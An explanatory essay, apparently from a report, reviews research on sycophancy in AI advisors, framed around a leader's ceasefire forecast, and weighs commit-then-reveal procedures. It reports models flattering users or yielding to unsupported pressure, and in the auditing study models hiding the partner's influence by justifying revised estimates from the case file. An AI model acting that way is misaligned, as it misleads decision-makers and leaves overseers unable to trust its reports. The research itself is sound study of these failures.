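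In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that agreeable advice could also help. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and working out a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

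On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, yet it moved people away from their leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's choices varied), or about a fifth. Part of this may be an artefact of the three yes-or-no decisions, where people have little room to become more extreme. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices for those three, the gap shrank by 0.13 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had expected it to widen.

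Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot told to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of its considerations that supported their leaning rose to 77%, and the gap was about the same as without any chat. So sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice.

The two studies compared chatbots with different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no advice, so even slanted advice could help. Every group in Batista and Griffiths's study used a chatbot, and the ordinary chatbot did badly compared with one that chose sequences at random. So an agreeable advisor can be better than no advisor and still much worse than an impartial one.

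In both studies, people became more confident after talking to an ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer, so they had some reason to be more confident. But the more sycophantic chatbot made them even more certain and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. A president who feels surer after talking to an advisor may therefore have learned less than he thinks.

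How much he learns depends on whether the advisor raises anything he hadn't considered. Suppose it gives him six arguments that the ceasefire will last and four that it won't. If he had already thought of five of the six and only one of the four, he hears one new argument for his view and three against it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that something like this explains their result. In the number puzzle, a sequence chosen to fit a participant's guess could never show that the guess was too narrow. The president would have the same problem if he asked for examples of similar ceasefires and the advisor listed only those that had lasted.

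## What moves a language model: the evidence, the speaker or the audience?

The employee in Prendergast's model agrees with his boss because the boss uses his own opinion to judge the employee's work. The usual explanation of sycophancy in language models is similar. Companies train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people and these rating models tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. If a rater holds a mistaken belief, the chatbot may get a higher rating by agreeing with it.

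Seeking approval probably explains part of the behaviour, but experiments from 2026 suggest that models also give too much weight to claims from people they have no reason to please. Shapira and colleagues tested two predictions that follow if a model agrees with the president only to please him. The model should follow his claims more readily than anyone else's, and it should agree more often when he will read the answer.

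### The same claim from different speakers

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions from an academic test and kept the ones each model answered correctly. They then added a sentence supporting the wrong answer that another model had found most plausible. They varied only the source of the claim, which was the user ("I believe the answer is C"), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or an automatic lookup tool.

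The models followed the user more often than the friend, but far less often than the credible sources. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the professor's. Most models also shifted nearly as much when the user said a tool had returned the answer as when the tool actually returned it. An AI advisor might likewise give a leader's claim that "my intelligence service says so" almost as much weight as a report from the service itself.

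Shapira and colleagues also told the models that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose, as Bayes' rule requires. A reliable enough source can justify giving up a correct answer. Suppose a question has ten options and the model gives the suggested one a 5% chance. If a source is right 90% of the time and its mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong options, it is 0.9 / (0.1/9) = 81 times as likely to name the suggested option when that option is correct as when it is wrong. The suggestion should then raise the model's 5% to 81%.

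| Source's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the suggested answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 11% |
| 50% | 9 | 32% |
| 90% | 81 | 81% |

In the last row the model should switch, even though the experimenters picked the suggestion because it was wrong. (The ratio would be lower if the source, like most people, tended to make the most plausible mistake.) So a high rate of adopting false claims from reliable sources doesn't prove bad judgment. Switching because the user merely said "I believe" is harder to defend, since that statement came with no record of accuracy.

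### Who will see the answer

Shapira and colleagues tested the effect of an audience by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models could answer questions about who would read the reply, so they had not simply overlooked the instruction. A side task also checked whether they used this information when points depended on it.

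Deutsch and Gerard's students made fewer errors behind partitions than face to face, but privacy made no difference to the models. This suggests that the models were not tailoring each answer to its reader. It is weaker evidence against approval training as the original cause, because training could have left a general habit of overrating what users say, which can persist even when the user won't see the answer. In both conditions, the instructions also said that only factual correctness would count, an assurance presidents seldom give their advisors.

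Further tests on two older, smaller models weaken the case that models respond only to evidence. In some, the user expressed a wish, such as "I really want the answer to be B", which has no bearing on the answer to an exam question. Qwen2.5 abandoned its correct answer in 73.6% of these cases, compared with 51.3% when the user expressed a belief or a doubt. For Llama-3.1 the two rates were almost equal, at 57.7% and 57.4%. An advisor built on either model might well raise its estimate of the ceasefire's chances because the president badly wants it to last.

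Empty arguments also changed the models' answers. Qwen2.5 changed 38.1% of its correct answers when the user pushed back without giving a reason, and 72.1% when the user added something like "The relevant principle points to B" without naming the principle. Llama-3.1 gave way in most cases, 89.7% with an empty argument and 84.7% without one. One system prompt against sycophancy cut Llama-3.1's response to wishes to 4.3%, but the model still gave in to 79.2% of the empty arguments, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 57.0% to 35.9%. Newer models may do better, but the tests on the four frontier models did not include wishes or empty arguments.

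### A superior's unsupported disagreement

The closest test of a leader's opinion given without evidence comes from accounting. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had eight language models, in twelve settings with different amounts of reasoning, play a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company has set aside $850,000 for customers who may not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million. Management explains the difference, and in half the trials it also supplies three supporting documents.

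The model gives its own estimate and then receives a message that someone considers the estimate too high or too low. The message includes the sentence "No further information or documents are provided." The challenger is the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). Wang measured each change as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. In the table, a minus sign means movement towards management's lower figure. The documents column compares first estimates made with and without the documents.

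| Model | Three documents | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −70 | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −49 | −4 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −44 | −20 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −10 | −32 | +30 | −12 | +4 |
| Gemma 4 with reasoning | −58 | −59 | +77 | +3 | +71 |

Haiku 5.5 changed its estimate three times as much in response to the partner's opinion as in response to the documents. Opus 5.5 changed its estimate by 49 points in response to the documents and by only 4 when the partner called it too high. This comparison is rough because the documents came with the original question and the partner's view came afterwards, but it distinguishes the models better than their response to the partner alone. The partner's challenge significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the twelve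 settings, and the colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven.

The GPT-6 models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates when the CFO, who has a stake in the result, called the estimates too high. The outside reviewer, who has no stake, moved the models at least as much as the colleague did. Wang concludes that the models distinguish challengers by whether they have a stake in the result rather than by whether they belong to the firm. Treating challengers this way is sensible up to a point, because a CFO who wants a lower figure will call the estimate too high whether or not it is.

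But a CFO who calls the estimate too low is arguing against his apparent interest, so his view should carry more weight, just as the cheerful president's rare prediction of a collapse does. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ignored him in this case too. Gemma 4 with reasoning accepted his view every time, though it may just have been cautious in general, since it raised its estimate for nearly anyone who asked.

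The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 also favoured caution. They raised their estimates for some challengers but almost never lowered them, and they seldom went beyond the audit team's original expectation. An advisor with the same habit might lower its estimate of the ceasefire's chances whenever the president sounded worried but ignore him whenever he sounded confident. Anyone who tested it only with an overconfident president would think pressure didn't affect it. Auditors have reason to fear a reserve that is too small, but a leader who wants to be cautious can set a stricter threshold for acting without changing the estimate.

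Some messages from the partner or the CFO included a career hint. The partner mentioned that the model was the front runner for promotion, and the CFO mentioned that his company would soon be recruiting. To control for the added length, Wang also tested versions with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a booked conference room. Sonnet 5.5 moved toward the partner's view by an average of 25 points after the plain challenge, 10 after the challenge with the conference room sentence and 2 after the one with the promotion hint. The conference room has no bearing on unpaid bills, so a model that responded only to evidence would have moved equally far with and without that sentence.

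Across all settings, the career hints reduced movement by 5.8 points compared with the irrelevant sentences. They also made the models 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter upwards and 59 points more likely to mention a threat to independence. The models rarely gave in to the apparent bribe, but both hints also contained praise, which may explain part of the reduction. An earlier filler sentence, in which the partner approved of the model's working papers, reduced yielding by itself. Compared with that sentence, the career hints reduced movement significantly in only four settings.

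In older experiments, human auditors became more willing to approve a misstated account when a superior told them to. But no humans did Wang's task, so it is hard to say whether the models are more or less independent than people. The cases also have no correct answer, so Wang could measure movement but not accuracy. An experienced partner's view may deserve some weight even without a stated reason, so part of the movement could be legitimate updating.

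The models' explanations reveal little about what moved them. When they revised an estimate, they usually justified the new figure from the case file and mentioned the partner who had challenged them in only a minority of cases. Someone who read only the final report would mistake the partner's opinion for the model's own analysis. Wang suggests telling the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but did not test this instruction.

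### Less yielding, less updating

A model can look less sycophantic simply because it rarely changes its answer. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had got wrong and suggested the correct answer to each, so half of all the suggestions were right and half were wrong.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
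| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A model that adopted every correct suggestion and no false one would score 50% in both columns. Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of the credible sources' suggestions, so it must have adopted at least 96% of their false ones. Opus 5 adopted 27%, so it can't have adopted more than 54% of their correct ones. The rates depend on both how readily a model concedes and how well it distinguishes good suggestions from bad, so they don't establish which model had better judgment. An advisor like Opus 5 would be safer with a president who is bluffing, and one like Sonnet 5 might be more useful to a president who has just read a reliable report.

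Instructions to resist the user had a similar drawback. When Shapira and colleagues tried system prompts that warned only about the user's opinion, the models became less willing to follow the user, but also less willing to follow experts, textbooks and tools. The two effects had a correlation of 0.87 among the frontier models.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they trained models to stand firm. They tested four small open models on questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, arithmetic and the truth of claims. If a model's first answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a passage supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own view.

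Before any further training, Llama-3.1 gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure, and Qwen3 gave up 17.1%. Both models corrected fewer of their mistakes when the evidence came from the user. Llama-3.1 corrected 60.7% after a reference note and 53.9% after the user stated the same facts, while Qwen3 corrected 53.7% after the note and 40.0% after the user's statement. A president who passes on a true report in his own words may therefore persuade an AI advisor less than the report itself would.

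Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies, one good and one bad, to prefer the good one. One training run used pairs that rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, a second used pairs that rewarded correcting a mistake after seeing evidence, and a third used both. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1, in percentage points, on questions it had not seen in training.

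| Training and type of question | Yielding to pressure | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the user's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure, checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Both goals, checking claims | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Resist pressure, obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Update on evidence, arithmetic | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |

In the first row, the training reduced useful updating more than it reduced yielding. Someone who tested the new model only under pressure would have called the training a success. The trade-off is avoidable, since in the third row the same training on obscure facts made the model both firmer and more responsive to evidence. Training for both goals reversed most of the damage on checking claims, but across all four models and four question types, it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of 16 cases.

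### Shared parts inside the model

Both groups looked inside the models to find out why the two behaviours are hard to separate. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Shapira and colleagues estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the likelihood of sycophantic answers. They left alone the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then zeroed the 1,000 that seemed to support sycophancy most, about one in every ten million weights.

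Zeroing selected weights in Llama-3.1 reduced the share of answers it changed to suit the user from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions. Zeroing 1,000 similar weights chosen at random left the share at 57.4%. Most of the model's other abilities were almost unchanged, but it also became less responsive to reliable sources. Measured in log odds, the effect of their correct claims fell by 53% and that of their false claims by 40%. In Qwen2.5, correct claims lost less of their effect (25%) than false ones (36%), so the loss doesn't have to fall mainly on useful updating.

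Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only examples of updating on reliable sources, with no user opinions. About a third of the 1,000 weights it selected had also been selected in the search for sycophancy. By comparison, two searches for sycophancy with different examples shared 70–85% of their weights, so sycophancy and updating on reliable sources overlap but are far from identical. Removing the sycophancy weights had no consistent effect on other behaviour people call sycophancy, such as overpraising a user's poem or endorsing everything the user feels.

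Ma and colleagues looked for the components that contributed most when a model yielded to pressure and when it updated on evidence. On questions about common misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating. They also compared the directions in which pressure and evidence shifted the model's internal activity. The similarity was between 0.40 and 0.84 for every combination of model and question type, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

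Some of the parts that the two behaviours share may simply produce the new answer, since both involve reading a second message and replacing one answer with another. Shapira and colleagues have some evidence against this. A search based on recalling facts selected far fewer of the same weights, and zeroing the weights hardly affected the model's ability to learn new labels from examples. But neither study shows that the shared parts assess how strong a piece of evidence is. If they only make the model more likely to change its answer, the assessment could happen elsewhere, and training might be able to improve it separately.

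Ma and colleagues tried to separate updating from yielding by removing from each one's direction the part it shared with the other, then pushing the model's activity along what was left. With this correction, 10 of the 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5 before it.

### Hard questions and distant views

How often a model yields also depends on what someone asks it. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions with reasoning turned off. In each conversation, the user let the model answer first, then pushed a particular answer three times. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model ended up endorsing the user's answer, excluding those in which it agreed from the start.

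| Question | Endorsed the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Fact that is easy to check | 1.3% |
| Puzzle in which one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Puzzle in which the model must combine four or more clues | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | 13.1% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

In Yang and colleagues' study, the type of question explained far more of the variation than the choice of model, which helps reconcile their results with those of Shapira and colleagues. Sonnet 5 almost never gave up a simple fact in Yang and colleagues' tests, yet its 78% in Shapira and colleagues' experiment means that it adopted at least 56% of the user's false suggestions. Those suggestions concerned harder questions, and Shapira and colleagues asked only for the letter of an answer, so the model could not check the claim in writing.

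Yang and colleagues also separated puzzles that a model could reliably solve from those it couldn't. On the hard puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could find the answer and 35.5% when they could not. So in most cases where a model seemed to abandon the truth, it didn't have the answer and followed someone who sounded sure. That can be reasonable if the speaker is likely to know more, but these users had shown no sign that they did. When Yang and colleagues let two of the models reason as much as possible, neither gave in on any puzzle. Reasoning would help less with a ceasefire, because an advisor can't work out from its own reports whether the opposing commander has telephoned.

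The strength of the pressure mattered little. Users who only repeated their answer succeeded 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than those who added a fallacious argument (12.9%) or an emotional appeal (13.2%). Of the concessions that lasted to the end, 84% came after the first push, so a president can change an advisor's answer without insisting.

It is less clear whether being a president gives the speaker more influence over a model. Wang describes conflicting studies of authority. In one, an endorsement from a verified source reversed most of a model's correct answers, but in another, presenting the user as an expert had a negligible effect. Models may respond more to an outside source that appears to support a claim than to the user's own title, but these studies differ in too many ways to settle the question.

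How much a model shifts toward a view may also depend on how far that view is from its own. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), eight models judged 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different position. They closed 30–50% of the gap on average when that position was one or two points away, but only 7–24% when it was four or more points away. The forecasting formula, by contrast, applies the same weight to a large gap as to a small one. But the pattern did not carry over to a small set of factual questions, so it is probably better evidence of how a model handles a leader's values than of how it handles his forecasts.

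Wang and Koch also found that models generally gave a view more weight when it appeared as their own earlier judgment. If an aide's meeting summary wrongly attributed the president's optimism to the advisor, the advisor might accept it more readily than if the president had expressed it himself. The more capable models resisted a majority of other speakers but gave in to a unanimous group. Giving in would be a mistake if a president and his ministers agreed only because they had all read the same briefing.

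### A leader who may know something

The users in the quizzes had no private information. On questions that a model had already answered correctly, every suggestion was false, so a model that ignored all users would get a perfect score. An advisor that ignored the president would miss anything he knew that it didn't. Rarely yielding in a quiz is therefore weak evidence that a model would advise a president well.

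A quiz also records only whether the model switches answers, so it can't show when an advisor has moved its estimate in the right direction but too far.

Wang's audit is closer to the president's case. The answer is a number, nobody can look it up, and one challenger outranks the model. But the model was told that the partner had supplied no new information, while a president usually doesn't specify what he knows. A model could be right to change its answer more for a president who may have seen secret intelligence than for a partner who has read the same file as the model.

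The partner was also a superior with no obvious stake in the figure, while the CFO had a stake but no authority over the model. A president who negotiated the ceasefire has both authority and a stake. The models' resistance to the CFO suggests that they might discount such a president's view, but their deference to the partner suggests that they might not. The experiment had no challenger with both traits, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

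Some of the faults would matter whatever the president knows. Having read an intelligence report does not make his wish for peace better evidence, and a remark about a conference room should not change how much weight the model gives his view. Training a model only to stand firm is more dangerous when he has private information, because the model can miss more.

Before relying on an instruction to resist the president, his staff could test it on two versions of the same conversation. In one, he says only that the ceasefire will last. In the other, he adds that the guns have gone, and satellite images confirm it. The instruction is useful if it makes the advisor change its advice less in the first version but not in the second. The comparison still wouldn't show how much the advice should change in either version. Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL to answer that question.

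## Does committing to an estimate first make later revisions better?

To measure how far an advisor's estimate moved, we need to know what it was before the advisor learned the leader's view. If a leader mentions his optimism in the same message as his question, the advisor may answer 63% without having made an estimate of its own. Asking it afterwards what it would have said is less reliable, because it has already read his view. Commit-then-reveal has the advisor record an independent estimate before it learns what the leader thinks. But an advisor that has committed to 30% may defend that figure against good evidence.

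### The procedure

The president's staff first give the advisor the question without the president's view. The advisor writes down a 30% chance and its reasons, such as that two of the three brigades at the front have not pulled back. The estimate later shows how far the advisor moved, and the reasons show whether anything the president adds is new. Neither could be checked if the advisor were only told to form a view silently.

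Before hearing him, the advisor also records how far it would move if he agreed or disagreed. Suppose it trusts him as much as the first president in the earlier table, who predicts success in 80% of the ceasefires that last and 20% of those that collapse. It writes that it would go to 63% if he predicted success and to 10% if he predicted collapse. Staff can check this plan before he says a word, because the possible revisions have to average out to the present estimate. The chance that he will predict success is 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.38, and

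0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10% ≈ 30%.

Suppose the advisor had instead planned to raise its estimate to 63% if the leader was optimistic and keep it at 30% if he was pessimistic. Before learning his view, it would expect its revised estimate to average about 43%. Either its original 30% was too low, or it was planning to revise toward his view only when he was optimistic.

Stating in advance how far it will revise its estimate is one way for an advisor to apply the independence principle, but an advisor that overrates every president will plan too large a revision and then make it.

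Staff then reveal the president's view, and the advisor gives its revised estimate and a reason. If it had planned to move to 46% but moves to 63%, it should be able to name something the plan did not account for, such as a telephone call. If it can't, the extra 17 points are probably capitulation.

The advisor's stated reason is weaker evidence than the figures. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers randomly selected a model's choice and then asked the model to explain it. The explanations fitted whichever choice was selected, so they could not show what had caused it. An advisor's reason is most useful when it includes a fact that someone can check.

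The last step is a *reconsideration control*. Staff take a copy of the conversation and ask the advisor to think again, without telling it anyone's view. Because a model's answers vary, staff should run both the control and the version with the president's view many times. If the control copies average 36% and the copies given the president's view average 63%, his view accounts for 27 points of the rise from 30%, and thinking again accounts for the other 6.

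### When a model can see its first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are less likely to change an answer when they can see that they gave it. Each model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another model had chosen the same latitude or the opposite one, or gave it no advice. The prompt stated the other model's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers had invented the other model, so they could pair any advice with any stated accuracy.

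The researchers left the model's first answer visible in the conversation in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. This let them measure its initial confidence and then ask again without the model remembering its answer, which is impossible with people.

The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. These averages include cases where the advice agreed with the first answer or was missing. The next table covers only opposing advice.

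| Model | Changed its mind, first answer hidden | Changed its mind, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

GPT-4o gave in to opposing advice so often that seeing its first answer made little difference. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and only 0.7% when it was visible. A control in which the model reconsiders without learning the leader's view therefore has to show the first estimate if the main test does. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of the leader's view with the effect of the model seeing its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, but they did not analyze it further because it did not follow the advice.

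Gemma 3 12B resisted changing only its own answers. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). Gemma also did not simply copy whatever answer it was shown. On an easy question about even numbers, it changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that the researchers had falsely presented as its own, but only 8.8% of the visible answers it had actually given.

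The same model also gave opposing advice too much weight. With its first answer hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as an ideal Bayesian's after opposing advice, and 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. Suppose a model is 75% confident and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds should fall to

3 × 3/7 = 9/7, which as a probability is 56%,

so the model should keep its answer. Moving 2.58 times as far would take it down to 27%, and it would switch. The ratios for opposing and supporting advice were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

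With two options, an ideal Bayesian should switch to a source's answer only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the source's accuracy. When the source was right 70% of the time, Gemma 3 12B usually switched unless it was at least 96% confident. When the source was right only 50% of the time, the model still usually switched unless it was at least 77% confident.

Models can therefore stick too closely to their first answer and also revise it too readily, and these errors can partly offset each other. The next table shows how many percentage points each model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal.

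| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer visible | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | +21 | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8 | +14 | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −15 | +14 | −31 | −25 |

After opposing advice, both Gemma models' confidence was closer to the ideal on average when they could see their first answer. This favours committing first, but the improvement came from one error offsetting another. The models lost more confidence than the advice justified, and seeing their first answer gave them an unjustified boost. When there was no advice to overreact to, seeing the answer made all three models too confident. An average error near zero can also hide large errors in both directions.

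These results may not carry over to a president's advisor. The questions were trivia, the advice was presented as coming from a machine with a stated accuracy, and the models are old (GPT-4o and o1-preview came out in 2024, Gemma 3 in March 2025). The ideal Bayesian also treated the two models' errors as unrelated, although according to the prompt both had learned from the same data. Models with the same training data probably share some mistakes, so their agreement should count for less. If so, the tested models overrated supporting advice by more than the ratios suggest.

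### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated the comparison between hidden and visible answers on the leading models of 2026, but several newer experiments are relevant to parts of it.

*DERELAB* (2026) gave models logic problems in which later information sometimes changed the correct answer. On problems about rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43.3% of the conversations where it should have changed it. On problems about properties that pass from a category to its members, it did so in only 5.1%. The smaller GPT-5-mini almost always changed its answer when it should have. The models could always see their first answers, and the study had no comparison condition that hid them, so some of these failures may come from misunderstanding the new information rather than from committing to an answer first.

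*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had language models decide whether to convict a defendant as evidence came in over three rounds. The models gave too little weight to weak evidence that contradicted a stronger earlier signal, and telling them to follow Bayes' rule didn't fix this. A president's remark without reasons is weak evidence that arrives late, so an advisor that had already committed to an estimate might give it too little weight.

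Models make the opposite mistake in Kawada and Kellis (2026), *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. The paper measured the probability models assigned to each answer, then measured in separate trials how a suggested answer changed those probabilities. A Bayesian update gives the earlier odds full weight, which means raising them to the power of 1. On arithmetic questions, the power was between 0.20 and 0.65 for the nine models measured, so they gave their earlier odds too little weight.

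With a power of 0.4, the ceasefire advisor's odds of 3/7 would become about 0.71, or a 42% chance, even before counting the president's remark. A likelihood ratio of 4 would then raise the chance to 74%, instead of the 63% it would reach from the original odds. The models in these trials had no earlier answer in front of them, much like the models in Kumaran's hidden condition. Having the 30% written down might help correct this kind of forgetting, but Kawada and Kellis did not test that.

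### People who commit first

Deutsch and Gerard also tested commitment in their experiments with lines. Students who wrote down their own answer before learning the others' answers made far fewer errors, even when they expected to throw the sheet away. Commitment helped them because the others were wrong, and it would have kept them in error if the others had been right.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* suggests that people who judge first can become too sceptical. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and some then saw AI advice that contradicted their answer. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake. When they correctly switched to the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when they made a mistake.

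The *Delphi method*, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, combines commitment with anonymity. Experts each answer a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then answer again, usually for several rounds. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate judgments in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

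Delphi groups differ from discussion groups in anonymity as well as commitment. Members can't defer to the boss because they don't know which answer is his. The review also describes experiments in which people improved when researchers asked them again without feedback, so studies need a control group that reconsiders without feedback. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only a summary of the figures, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. An advisor might likewise revise better if staff gave it the president's reasons along with his conclusion.

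Forensic science has a procedure closer to commit-then-reveal. In 2006 Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched years earlier, but said the prints came from the case in which the FBI had wrongly matched a man to the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match. In 2015 Dror and others proposed *linear sequential unmasking*, in which an examiner analyses the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's. The examiner may later revise the analysis, within limits, but must document the changes.

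In the same year, Bradford Ulery and colleagues had 170 examiners mark the features of a crime-scene fingerprint before and after seeing a comparison print. In 90.3% of declared matches, the examiner had added or removed features after seeing the second print. Many of these changes may have been legitimate, since the second print can show an examiner where to look. But in the study's one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features after seeing the second print. Without the first set of markings, the false match might have looked as well supported as a true one.

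Ulery and colleagues studied how examiners change their minds, but did not test whether unmasking the evidence in sequence makes their conclusions more accurate. Few studies seem to have tested this directly. For an AI advisor too, there is better evidence that committing to an estimate first makes it visible when the advisor yields than that it improves the final estimate.

### Having someone else make the revision

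One way to avoid stubbornness is to have a new session of the model, with no memory of the first, revise the estimate. Staff give the new session the evidence, the 30% estimate, the reasons for it and the president's view. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a similar way to check a model's work, in which the reviewing session is not told that the same model produced it.

Kumaran's experiment suggests that a fresh instance would not be stubborn, since Gemma did not defend answers that it believed came from another model. But Gemma changed those answers as readily as it changed answers that were hidden from it, and when answers were hidden it greatly overrated opposing advice. A fresh instance may therefore be more likely to capitulate than the original advisor.

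An advisor might be less likely to switch to the leader's view if it isn't told which answer is its own. In Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), *When Identity Skews Debate*, copies of the same model answered a question, saw another copy's answer and then answered again. When two copies disagreed on a test of general knowledge, Qwen-32B switched to the other copy's answer 61 percentage points more often than it kept its own. Removing the labels that showed whose answer was whose reduced the difference to about 2 points.

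Choi and colleagues could treat equal weights as ideal because the copies were equally good. A president and an advisor have different evidence, so equal weights may not be ideal for them. Hiding who said 80% also hides that the speaker has just talked to the opposing commander. Staff could describe the sources without naming them, as "someone who has read forty field reports" and "someone with a direct account of the commander's intentions". The fresh instance would then have the relevant information, though it may guess who the second person is.

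A fresh instance is also prone to the same mistakes as the first. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopt a wrong answer more readily when it is a mistake they were already likely to make. If the first instance misread the field reports, another instance of the same model may accept the error. A model from a different developer would be a better choice if it forecasts equally well.

Staff can also do the final calculation themselves. If the advisor wrote down a likelihood ratio of 2 for the president's optimism, they can raise the 30% estimate to 46% without asking any model to weigh his view. This keeps the advisor from being stubborn or deferential once it learns his view, but the result depends on whether 2 was a good estimate. Scoring the independent and revised estimates over many forecasts would help correct the ratio. When the president supplies a new fact, staff can ask a model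 how much more common that fact is in ceasefires that last than in those that fail, and include the answer in the calculation.

Asking a model to check the president's claim and then revise its own estimate is riskier. In Kawada and Kellis's logic-puzzle tests, models adopted 93–100% of the suggested answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. An advisor might similarly conclude that the president's claim adds nothing to the reports and still raise its estimate.

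### When the first estimate is not independent

The advisor's estimate may reflect the president's view before anyone tells it what he thinks. If he has called the ceasefire durable in speeches, those speeches may be in its training data or turn up in a web search. Suppose its 30% estimate already includes a likelihood ratio of 2 for his public optimism. Without that optimism, the estimate would be 18%. If he repeats the speech in private, he adds no new evidence, so the advisor should stay at 30%. An observer who sees no change might praise the advisor's independence, even though the president's view had already raised its estimate by 12 points.

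Staff can limit the advisor's search to field reports, but they can't remove the president's speeches from a trained model. They can ask the advisor to list what it knows about his position and store the list with the first estimate. They can also give it the same reports with the names changed, or attribute the speeches to a president who expects collapse. If the average estimate changes, the president's public position probably influenced it. But changing the names can also remove real information, such as his record of sending monitors when he promised to.

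Chatbots that store notes about their users can also leak the president's view. Staff could test for this by setting up accounts that are identical except for one stored note. Half the accounts would have a note that the user expects the ceasefire to last, and half a note that he expects it to collapse. If the first estimates average 38% in one group and 27% in the other, the notes are moving them by 11 points. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test whether GPT-4.1 grades a piece of work differently after seeing an earlier score. The test included 100 runs without an earlier score and 100 with each of four scores. The surest remedy is to use an account with no stored memory.

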